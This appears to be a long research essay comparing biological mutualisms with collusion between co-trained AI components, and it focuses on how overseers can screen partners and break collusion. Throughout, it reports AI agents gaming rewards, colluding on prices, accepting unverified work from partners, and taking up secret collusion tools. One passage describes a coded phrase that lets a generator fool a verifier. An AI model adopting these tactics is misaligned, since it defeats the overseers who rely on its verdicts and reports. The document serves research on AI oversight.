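In 1994, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed treating many of these relationships as biological markets, in which individuals on one side compete for partners on the other, and supply and demand set the terms of exchange. A fungus that offers little phosphorus loses its place to a more generous one when many fungi compete for a few roots, but it can keep its place when roots are plentiful and fungi are scarce. Punishment is unnecessary because partners can leave for a better offer.

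In a market for partners, choice benefits the side that chooses. If a generator earned a point for each approved answer and could choose its verifier, it would score highest with the most lenient one. Verifiers rewarded for each answer they judged would then gain by becoming more lenient. This is an inference from the biology, but it suggests that the overseer should pair generators with verifiers.

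Sometimes a host can't tell good candidates from bad. In 2011, Marco Archetti and colleagues borrowed an idea from economics, screening, to explain how it might choose anyway. The host sets an entry cost that only good partners can bear, and the candidates sort themselves. If a place in the host is worth B, screening works when

cost to a good partner < B < cost to a bad partner

Suppose the host's reward, B, is 10, and entering takes 4 from a good partner and 12 from a bad one. The good partner gains 6 by entering and the bad one loses 2, so only the good one has a reason to enter. A larger reward can defeat this screening. If B rises to 15, both partners gain by entering.

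The bobtail squid is a proposed example of screening. It houses glowing bacteria in a light organ that contains chemicals harmful to them. Making light uses up oxygen, which may protect the bacteria that glow, so dim bacteria would be less likely to survive there. The screen would fail if a dim strain evolved some other protection.

### Choice and sanctions in the same plants

Most studies test for either partner choice or sanctions. Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023), in *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, tested for both in *Acmispon wrangelianus*, a wild legume. They collected eight strains of rhizobia from wild plants, ranging from useless to very helpful, and made a red and a green fluorescent version of each so that they could tell which strain had formed each nodule. Some plants received one strain and others two,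 covering all 28 possible pairs. With repeats and controls, the experiment used 592 plants of a single genotype.

More helpful strains formed more nodules, even when the plant had no other strain available. When two strains competed, the more helpful one tended to take the larger share of the nodules. The separate effects of the two strains explained 86% of the variation in that share, and the particular pairing explained about 4% more. The strains that formed more nodules did not grow faster in the laboratory, so growth rate doesn't explain their success.

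The helpful strains also left more living bacteria in each nodule, which Montoya and colleagues interpret as a sanction on the less helpful strains. They found this in nodules with one strain and in nodules shared by two. Underwood and colleagues, by contrast, found that the plant didn't single out the poor strain in the mixed pea nodules they examined.

Montoya and colleagues found that plants use both partner choice and sanctions, which they call "multiple sieves", even though effective choice might be expected to make sanctions unnecessary and lead plants to gradually lose them. Two imperfect sieves can have a large combined effect. If choice gives a good strain 80% of the nodules, and sanctions leave it with twice as many bacteria per nodule as its rival, the good strain ends up with eight times as many descendants.

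Plants given two strains also grew better, relative to the average of two plants each given one of those strains alone, when the more helpful strain took more of the nodules. This benefit may come mostly from pairs that included one of the two useless strains, which formed few or no nodules when they had a better competitor.

The evidence for a sanction is weaker here than in the soybean experiment that used argon. Toby Kiers and colleagues changed how much nitrogen a single strain could fix, whereas Montoya and colleagues compared eight strains that may differ in many ways. A helpful strain might simply be better at multiplying inside nodules. Montoya and colleagues also could not tell whether the plant selected the strains or the strains competed among themselves. Such competition could still act as screening if the most competitive strains were also the most helpful.

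Partner choice often fails to exclude laboratory mutants that fix no nitrogen but are otherwise almost identical to a good strain. A mutation can disable nitrogen fixation and leave the strain's signal intact. Montoya and colleagues suggest that natural strains may signal honestly because the genes for signalling and nitrogen fixation often lie close together, so bacteria tend to inherit both.

### When agreement becomes the reward

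The closest AI counterpart to an entry condition is a filter on training data. Experiments on such filters follow an earlier finding that a model can collapse if it trains long enough on its own judgement.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. But on the largest of three problem sets, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement. Developers can keep the peak performance by testing the model on a small set of labelled problems and stopping training before the collapse.

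### A gate on training tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that wrote its own training problems. As proposer, the model wrote a short Python program and an input, and as solver it predicted the output. A gate ran each program twice and admitted the task to the training pool only if the program worked and gave the same output both times.

The solver earned either a point for matching the true output or a reward equal to the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer always earned more when the solver failed, which meant missing the true output in some runs and missing the output the proposer had claimed in others.

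Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces a single whole number. The table gives accuracy on both tasks.

| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Deterministic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Truth | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
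| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the strict gate, the model improved under all three of the reward combinations that Pu and colleagues tried, out of four possible. Without the gate, every combination collapsed on Python, including the one that used the truth for both roles.

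Without the gate, truthful rewards failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or how decimals were displayed. Such programs have no single correct output for the solver to learn. Running a program did not provide ground truth here, because the proposer had written the program.

In the deterministic language, truthful rewards for the solver prevented a collapse even without the gate, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous programs. But the solver didn't clearly improve. The test contained 150 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points, and the 58% without the gate is hard to distinguish from the 60–63% with it. The strong evidence for the gate comes from the Python results.

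Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling the data matters more than designing the reward. But the gated runs still used ground truth. Even when neither reward used the true output, the gate ran every program and so provided outside information about which problems had a definite answer.

A strict gate may not always be enough. Shafayat and colleagues used maths problems with definite answers, which would have passed an equivalent gate, and the model still collapsed. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps. They also used a coefficient ten times larger on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have helped keep it stable. A longer run with a weaker penalty would be a harder test of the gate.

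### The truth-checked proposer

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no gate, checking the proposer against the truth surprisingly made the Python collapse faster. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think a truth-checked proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on a single answer, right or wrong.

The reward formulas also favour a solver that gives the same wrong answer every time. The solver gets the full reward for agreement, and a truth-checked proposer gets its full reward because the solver never finds the true output. If the solver consistently gave the right answer instead, the proposer would get nothing. The two roles therefore get more combined reward when the solver is consistently wrong, which is much worse for the overseer. This resembles collusion, but nobody tested for partner dependence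 by bringing back an earlier version of either role.

The paradox may not be general. In the deterministic language, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended at 38% and the other run ended at 18%, which is hard to reconcile with a faster collapse.

### How much a gate can leak

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that admitted a fixed share of the failed tasks. In these runs, neither reward used the ground truth.

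At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its actual accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Python accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse. It was 32.9% at a leak of 40%, slightly above its starting value, and fell below that value only at a leak of 70%.

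An overseer watching only the broad average would have missed an almost total failure on the task the model was training for. The gap on the training tasks showed the problem much earlier, but measuring it requires ground truth.

A gate with a fixed leak can also become too weak during training if the proposer starts to produce more tasks that fail the test. With a 5% leak, failed tasks make up about 0.6% of those admitted when one in ten proposed tasks fails, and 31% when nine in ten fail.

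Loosening the gate later did not help. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450 accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under a strict gate. Oddly, a gate that leaked 5% from the start reached 66.8%. The difference between the two leaky gates may be chance variation between runs, in which case the exact thresholds are less certain.

Even with a strict gate, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old tasks, and then levelled off. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new tasks at a suitable difficulty, not to the gate, because leaks of up to 20% let in hardly any more outputs. They suggest adding problems from outside.

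### Whether a gate is partner choice

The gate accepts or rejects tasks rather than partners. The proposer and solver were a single model with two prompts, so there was no other partner to choose, and the same model remained the proposer however many of its tasks failed.

Screening is a better comparison, because only working programs can pass the test, whoever wrote them. The screen isn't perfect, since a program that prints one of two outputs at random will match itself half the time. Running each program five times would cut that chance to about 6%.

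In actual partner choice, the overseer would test several candidate verifiers and train with the best. Dash and colleagues found that only the stronger of their fixed verifiers improved the generator, which suggests that the choice of verifier can matter a lot.

But a test before training can't detect weaknesses that appear only under pressure from the policy, like those of the fixed reward model in *Cooper*. As in the legumes, choosing a partner at the start works best when its later behaviour is also checked.

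### Mixing different partners

An overseer might also pair dissimilar components, hoping to make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models that set prices in a simulated market.

They began with a standard model of two sellers that keep prices high until one catches the other undercutting. Let C be a seller's profit per round from colluding, N its profit from competing and D its profit in a round when it undercuts its rival. The rival detects undercutting with probability ρ. Colluding is worthwhile if

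δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

where δ is the seller's patience, the weight it gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. If D is 15, C is 12 and N is 10, a seller whose rival always notices undercutting needs a patience of at least 0.6. If the rival notices only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.75. Collusion lasts only if both sellers meet the condition, so one impatient or poorly informed seller can be enough to break it.

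In the experiments, the prompt set each model's patience at 0.95 or 0. Each row of the table summarises ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient models | About 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% | 151 |
| One large, one small, both patient | 21% | 458 |
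| One patient model, one fixed Q-learning program | 2% | Never |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% | Never |

Q-learning is an older method that learns the value of each price by trial and error. The language models tried to hold prices steady, but the Q-learning programs kept changing theirs. A difference in model size only delayed collusion. The larger model set a steady high price, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

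Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and data weaken collusion. Their results fit this conclusion, but don't show whether collusion weakens because the models differ or because one of them is worse at colluding. The mixed pair's 10% is close to the midpoint between the figures for two patient models and two impatient ones, as we would expect if each impatient seller simply lowered the price. The researchers also didn't test a pair in which neither model could see its rival's prices, so the drop to 7% might come from missing data rather than unequal data.

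The effects were also weaker in a more capable model. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 57% above the competitive level. Giving the copies different levels of patience reduced this to 36%, and giving them unequal data reduced it to 42%, so substantial collusion remained. Instructing the two patient copies to avoid collusion lowered their prices to 29% below the competitive level. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban made collusion between two GPT-5-mini firms worse in the market they studied, so an overseer shouldn't rely on either result without testing its own prompt.

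Adding sellers did not steadily reduce prices. Three patient models charged 36% above the two-seller competitive level, four charged 11% above and five charged 3% above. Adding one component could therefore worsen collusion.

Mixing patient and impatient agents may not help much in co-training. It works in a market because sellers are tempted to undercut each other, and only concern for the future stops them. In Luo and colleagues' peer-checking game, accepting a partner's work was the better choice whatever the partner did, so an impatient agent had just as much reason to collude as a patient one. Withholding data may be more useful, but it can make honest checking harder. When Wang and colleagues hid programs from the tester in their split coder–tester system, the coder learned less.

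### Models that reward one another

Differences between partners can also make their mistakes easier to correct. Yang, Bian and colleagues (*Co-RL*, 2026) trained separate models on maths problems without using the correct answers. Each model answered a problem 12 times, and its most common answer became the label for its partner. Each answer scored 1 if it matched the partner's label and 0 otherwise.

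This uses agreement between two models instead of one model's agreement with itself, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Before training, Yang and colleagues measured this on 500 problems. The table shows three partners for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Partner | Exactly one model is right | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, answering again | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 24.2% | 3.8% |
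| Llama-3.1-8B, from another family | 29.4% | 1.8% |

The last column matters most for a checker, because a checker can't detect an error it shares with the model it checks. Changing the model family reduced these shared errors much more than changing the size did. Size was also the difference that failed to disrupt collusion in the pricing experiments, so an overseer should be wary of treating a small model and a larger one from the same family as independent.

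Results from training were similar. The four main models averaged 44.0% on seven benchmarks before training and 47.9% after training on their own majority votes. They averaged 49.8% when trained in pairs from different model families, with one partner in each pair seeing reworded problems. Training on the true answers gave about 48.9%. At the end of training, the votes of partners from different families still differed on about 40% of problems, compared with 20% for partners from the same family. Across 12 runs, pairs that disagreed more tended to gain more.

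The advantage over training on true answers is small, and the models trained only on maths, although some tests covered code and science. Protection against collapse is the more important benefit. In the longer comparisons, models that trained on their own votes got worse late in training, while paired models stayed stable and finished about 22 points higher on a maths test.

But paired models can still settle on a shared mistake. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with one right answer and one wrong one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' initial chances of answering correctly. If they learn at the same rate, both end up right when

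p₁ + p₂ > 1

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1. A model that trains on its own votes ends up right if its own chance is above one half.

Suppose one model starts with a 0.9 chance of giving the right answer and the other with a 0.2 chance. The second would become more and more wrong if trained alone, but when they train together, both learn the right answer. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3 instead, both learn the wrong answer, although the first would have learned the right one alone. Once they agree, both receive the full reward even if they are wrong, so training does not correct them. Gao and colleagues found this weakness in schemes that reward judges for agreeing.

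Yang and colleagues also trained three models in a ring, each labelling answers for the next, and all three improved. In a ring, no model rewards the model that rewards it, which might make an exchange of favours harder. The experiment didn't test this, and all three models could still converge on the same mistake.

### Agents that choose their own partners

So far, the overseer or experimenter has decided the pairings, but *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* let the agents choose. Before a game with three others, an agent could accept a secret tool that was described in the offer as unfair. The tool was either a private channel or a set of hints on how to work with a partner against the rest. An agent had to name a partner when it accepted, and the tool worked only if that partner also agreed.

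Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and some strongly preferred one partner. When accepting the hints, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose GPT-4.1 in 99%. The order of the names changed with every offer, so position in the list can't explain these preferences.

These were poor choices for an agent trying to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an active alliance. Both models had weaker preferences when offering the private channel, and 30% and 23% of those offers succeeded, respectively. Agents that could remember refusals might learn to approach a partner more likely to accept.

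In the game Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and can challenge one another's claims to expose bluffs. After smaller models formed alliances and could message each other privately, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score roughly tripled. About three-quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

One unwilling partner can prevent such an alliance, so an overseer might want to screen agents by offering them an unfair tool and admitting only those that refuse. However, an agent could easily pass this test and still be willing to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every openly unfair offer, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness, they accepted the private channel in 100% and 58% of cases, respectively. A real offer to collude is unlikely to be described as unfair, so the screening test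 should include offers with neutral descriptions.

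## How partnerships break down and why collusion can persist

If screening fails and components start to collude, the overseer has to end a partnership that benefits both of them. Biologists study how mutualisms break down, but usually because they want to prevent it, whereas the overseer wants to cause it.

In 2006, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways a mutualism can end. The partners can die out, one can become a parasite of the other, or one can abandon the partnership and live on its own. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists switching to a new partner as a separate way.

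Not all of these breakdowns would help an overseer. If a verifier stopped benefiting from a generator's tricks but was still fooled by them, the two would no longer be colluding, but the overseer would be just as badly off. The overseer needs the components to stop colluding and return to honest work.

### Ants that lost their pay

Whistling-thorn trees in East Africa feed ants with nectar and house them in hollow, swollen thorns. In return, some of the ants attack animals that eat the trees. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) examines what happens when large herbivores disappear. At a site in Kenya, fences had kept wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms out of six plots for ten years, while six other plots stayed open.

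Trees inside the fences had fewer working nectar glands and fewer swollen thorns. This hurt *Crematogaster mimosae*, the most common ant and a fierce defender of its trees. Its share of the trees fell by more than 30%, and its average colony shrank by 47%. Its workers were half as aggressive when researchers disturbed a tree, and they tended sap-sucking insects on twice as many branches. *C. sjostedti*, a rival ant that needs little nectar and nests in holes bored by beetles, doubled its share of the trees.

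Over eight years, trees occupied by the rival ant grew more slowly than trees with other ants and died at twice the rate. When the researchers removed the rival, beetle attacks fell by 77%. These comparisons are between trees with different ants, so they don't show that fenced trees as a whole did worse than trees exposed to browsing.

The breakdown did not require evolution. The trees were about 47 to 70 years old, so the same individuals had reduced what they gave the ants. In this respect, the breakdown resembles a change in an agent's memory more than a change in its weights, though this comparison is an inference.

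One ant species, *C. nigriceps*, kept receiving nectar from its trees inside the fences, perhaps because it prunes their buds, which may affect the trees in the same way as browsing. A partner can therefore keep receiving a reward after the original reason for it has gone, if the partner can trigger the reward itself.

### Plants that gave up their fungi

The thorn trees might have resumed providing full rewards if the herbivores had returned. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) looked for breakdowns that had lasted over evolutionary time. They combined records for 3,736 plant species with a family tree of seed plants to estimate when lineages had stopped associating with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the kind most plants use.

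The partnership has lasted more than 350 million years, and the researchers estimate that plants have completely lost it about 25 times. The loss was stable only where the plants had another way to get nutrients. Some had switched to other fungi or to nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others had become carnivores or parasites, or had grown dense clusters of fine roots. Some plants gained the substitute before they lost the original fungi, and others gained it afterwards.

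Pines made their switch more than 200 million years ago. Plants with no known substitute all lost their fungi within the last 30 million years. These lineages may soon die out or take the fungi back, or they may have partners that biologists haven't found yet.

The overall pattern held when Werner and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the fungal records were wrong. But their method counts only losses in plant lineages with living descendants, so it can't show how often breakdown ends in extinction. It also can't show what started each loss, and harmful fungi may have driven some plants to switch.

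Partners can also become too scarce to rely on. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability* reports 12 losses of a partnership between plants and ants, all apparently in generalist plants and at high altitudes where ants were scarce. Bacteria can abandon a partner much faster. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, a partnership between bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids broke down under stresses that threatened both. Becoming self-sufficient may have been the best way to cope.

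### Whether breakdown is rare

Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 against biologists' common assumption that mutualisms are on the verge of breakdown. Some 25 complete losses in 350 million years fit her view, as does the shortage of fitness data on successful cheats that Emily Jones and colleagues noted in *Cheaters must prosper*. Werner and colleagues also cite studies in which mutualistic bacteria seldom stopped being mutualists, and those that did were more likely to return to living freely than to become parasites.

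Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation*, found evidence that partnerships do break down. They tested 85 samples of rhizobia from ten wild populations of a Californian legume. Six formed nodules but didn't fix nitrogen for the plant, and another six failed to form nodules reliably. The bacteria's family tree suggested that they had lost nitrogen fixation at least three separate times and the ability to form nodules five times.

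Both sides can be right, because the unhelpful bacteria appeared only at the tips of the tree. Breakdown had happened repeatedly but had produced no long-lived lineages. Mutation may keep creating unhelpful strains while selection keeps removing them. If one bacterium in 1,000 loses nitrogen fixation in each generation, and such bacteria leave 5% fewer descendants, they will make up about 2% of the population. But selection may not always remove them, because an earlier study that included some of the same strains found some unhelpful strains that were more common than helpful ones.

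A mutualism can also survive a parasitic phase. In the model from *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, many partnerships that became parasitic later reached stable mutualism, although others went extinct.

If collusion behaves similarly, an overseer shouldn't expect it to collapse from internal conflict. Something outside the partnership may have to change, as it did for the thorn trees.

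### Changing one thing at a time

Cahyono tested which outside changes stop AI agents from colluding once they have begun. The agents played the peer-checking game, in which a message limit stops them from sending the logs that the rules require for acceptance. Each pair played with the reward until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. Because every change was tested on the same histories, differences in how the pairs had come to collude could not explain the results.

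The study used 45 saved histories, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs. Most runs lasted three to five episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
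| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion continued after the reward stopped. Even in GPT-6-Luna, where it fell to 56%, the fall occurred in only eight of 15 histories. Removing the instruction to maximise reward made no further difference to that model. One DeepSeek agent noted in its reasoning that the reward had stopped, then accepted anyway.

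Cahyono also took histories from before the pairs began to collude, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't just repeating their last few.

But the persistence may depend on the task. In a pilot with five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions by searching a database instead of checking code. They still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward ended without notice, but in only one of 25 when they were told it had ended.

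### Why the penalty was a weak test

The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the complete log. An agent's own verdict then earned the following:

| Verdict | Partner's work is correct | Partner's work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 − 10 = 0 | −10 |
| Reject | 0 | 10 |

If the partner were always right, accepting and rejecting would earn the same reward. If it were right 87% of the time, like the base model that Luo and colleagues used, rejecting would earn only 2.6 points more on average. The penalty therefore barely met the deterrence condition. The agents had little chance to discover such a small difference in four episodes, but a larger penalty might have worked.

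Agents received an audit message stating which rule they had broken and how many points they had lost for it. The message greatly reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion in all 15 histories, but had much less effect on the other two models. The payoffs were the same as under the unexplained penalty, so GPT-6-Luna must have responded to the explanation.

### Replacing one colluder

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. This created the fresh partner that the test for partner dependence requires. With the reward still in place, the replacement reduced joint acceptance from 78% to 33% in GPT-6-Luna, from 100% to 79% in DeepSeek and from 97% to 49% in Gemini. The colluders' gains therefore depended on their partners' experience, which meets this condition for collusion.

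The remaining agent's behaviour depended much less on its partner. After the reward stopped, it still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts in GPT-6-Luna, 99% in DeepSeek and 56% in Gemini. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded, but an overseer relying on the remaining agent's approvals would still have been misled. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new made no difference. The newcomer had some influence, since the remaining GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners.

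Collusion often came back while the reward continued. The table shows how many pairs accepted each other's work in two more episodes within five episodes of the swap.

| Pair | One colluder kept | Both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Two different models | 69 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

Choosing a newcomer from another model family therefore didn't prevent collusion, but it did affect how quickly collusion returned, because some models accepted sooner than others. Collusion returned faster with a DeepSeek newcomer than with one of the colluder's own model.

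The remaining colluder may have done little to persuade its new partner. Two fresh GPT-6-Luna agents each accepted 31% of the time, so if their verdicts were independent, both would accept in about 10% of episodes, and they did so in 12%. When a colluder accepted 75% of the time and a newcomer 40%, the same calculation gives 30%, close to the actual 33%. Collusion returned faster mainly because one of the two agents was already accepting. Gemini was the only model in which the newcomer accepted clearly more often than a fresh agent in a fresh pair, at 49% compared with 22%.

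### What the agents had to forget

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, but an overseer might want to keep the useful parts. So Cahyono tried deleting just one part of each memory when the reward stopped.

| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

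Collusion survived in eight of the nine cases. Its persistence also depended on how it had begun. Deleting the messages left collusion at 96% among Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work, but reduced it to 22% among those that had drifted into it without an agreement. Open agreements may have left traces elsewhere in memory, such as in the reasons for verdicts.

Another pilot suggests that the memory of being rewarded kept collusion going. After the reward stopped, five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 24% of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Recent unrewarded acceptances did not sustain collusion. Pairs with full memories stayed at 72% throughout. This finding is tentative because it rests on only five histories from one model.

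GPT-6-Luna's collusion was also narrow. In another pilot, an auditor asked agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully said no. The colluding agents did not lie in any of 60 answers. When the partner admitted the work might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted only two of 27 pieces of wrong work. They had learned to accept summaries, but showed little general loyalty to each other.

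### Repairing the channel

When Cahyono repaired the channel so that it could carry complete logs, colluding agents rejected faulty work almost as reliably as agents with wiped memories, and nobody had to catch them breaking the rule first.

This test measured how agents judged faulty work when the evidence was available. It doesn't show whether they would insist on the log if a partner failed to send it. Luo and colleagues' untrained agents often didn't, even when there was room to send the whole log. Agents may therefore need a reward for checking honestly as well as the means to do it.

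### Pricing programs that meet a new rival

Cahyono contrasts these agents with pricing programs trained by Q-learning. Those programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, but Cahyono cites work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn showing that this collusion is fragile when the programs meet a new rival. Each program has fitted its prices to the rival it trained with.

The program's estimates of what each price will earn therefore depend on how that rival reacts. Suppose a high price earned 12 because the old rival matched it, while a competitive price earned 10. If a new rival undercuts the high price, that price might earn only 4. The estimates are then wrong, and the program earns less by following them.

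Cahyono's explanation is that language models learn a more general belief, that a summary is enough evidence, and apply it to any partner. But the learners also played different games. A high price is profitable only if the rival's price stays high too, whereas accepting a partner's work is rewarded whatever the partner does. A Q-learning program might therefore keep its habit with a new partner in the checking game, and a language model might lose its habit with a new partner in a market.

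Cahyono ran a pricing game with GPT-6-Luna, but the results were inconclusive. In three markets where two firms had learned to collude, replacing one of them moved prices out of the collusive range in 21 of 30 periods. However, the new firms charged more than a monopolist would, so collusion ended without a return to competition.

### Which biological predictions hold

Cahyono doesn't use biology, so the following comparisons are inferences. The ant study suggests that a partnership should weaken when the condition that made it worthwhile disappears. For the agents, that condition was the blocked channel, which left them to choose between accepting work blindly and rejecting good work. Consistent with this, repairing the channel ended blind acceptance of faulty work. The fungal study suggests that a breakdown lasts when the partners can get the same benefit another way. With a working channel,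 agents can earn points by checking properly.

Stopping the reward is a poorer match for the ant study. Ants that lose their nectar have less food and their colonies shrink, whereas agents that lose their points can keep colluding because accepting takes no more effort than rejecting. The ants also had ten years to respond, while the agents usually had five episodes. Biology gives us reason to expect unrewarded collusion to fade if maintaining it takes extra effort, which was not the case here.

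Replacing one agent stopped joint acceptance at first, but the remaining agent kept its habit, and collusion often returned while the reward continued. The prediction that removing one of two closely matched partners would disable the other was therefore less accurate. It was based on a fungus that can't form spores without its bacteria. A bean plant is a better comparison. It meets new soil bacteria each generation, and the partnership forms again because both sides still gain from it. Similarly, a new agent that faces the same reward can learn the same behaviour.

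All the main results come from one game with code-checking tasks. Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and pairs that started later might stop more easily. Because DeepSeek colluded almost all the time, a change that weakened its tendency to collude might not have shown up.

The most important limit on applying this result to co-trained components is that these agents' weights never changed. If training had put the same behaviour into the weights, a wiped agent might collude from its first episode. The overseer would then have to train the behaviour out or restore weights saved before the collusion began, which would also lose whatever else the model had learned since.

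## How far the biology applies to AI training

The comparison between co-trained components and living partners depends on four premises:

1. Training keeps what scores well, much as natural selection keeps what reproduces well.
2. The components have separate interests.
3. The overseer resembles a host, because it can withhold what the components need.
4. The biology adds something to the economics of collusion and the theory of reward hacking.

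### Selection without a population

Biologists often use Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, seems to have no individuals, because it takes one network, calculates which small change to its weights would reduce its error fastest, and makes that change.

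*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient training as selection acting on the weights. One objection is that the changes aren't random, because the gradient sets their direction. The paper answers that selective breeding also controls how offspring vary and still meets Lewontin's conditions. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation that training selects from, but notes that training has no equivalent of mutation to replenish that variation.

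There is a mathematical reply to both problems. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network that receives small random changes to all its weights, again and again. It keeps any change that lowers its error, U. It keeps a change that raises the error by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. If the changes are very small, the weights, x, on average follow

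dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U

where σ is the typical size of a change. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Random variation and selective retention can therefore follow the same path as gradient descent, without a population. But the result covers only the simplest kind of evolution, and leaves out competition between individuals and movement between hosts.

Reinforcement learning is a closer match, because a policy can give many different answers to the same question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat those answers as the population. They analyse group-relative policy optimisation, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then

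dp/dt = −η(J/s)p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The equation is closely related to one that biologists use for types that spread when their fitness is above average. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. When Rad and colleagues artificially corrupted the rewards in a coding task, accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

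A verifier that approves everything has a J of 0, so the equation predicts that learning will stall, whereas a negative J would make the model worse. The 19-point fall in the unprotected run by Dash and colleagues must therefore have had a further cause, such as changes to the shared weights or an earlier period when J was negative.

A code between the components can make J negative. One example is the generator that marks its bluffs with "verified by substitution". If half its answers are bluffs, a verifier that looks for the phrase accepts 25% of the correct answers and 67% of the wrong ones. J is then −0.42, and training at first makes wrong answers more common.

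The general principle that rewarded behaviour spreads therefore carries over well to AI training. Results that depend on population size or rare mutations, such as Veller and colleagues' long-run predictions about mutualism, are much less likely to carry over. The equation also implies that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, so collusion must first appear by chance or as a side effect of training on something else.

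### Two roles in one set of weights

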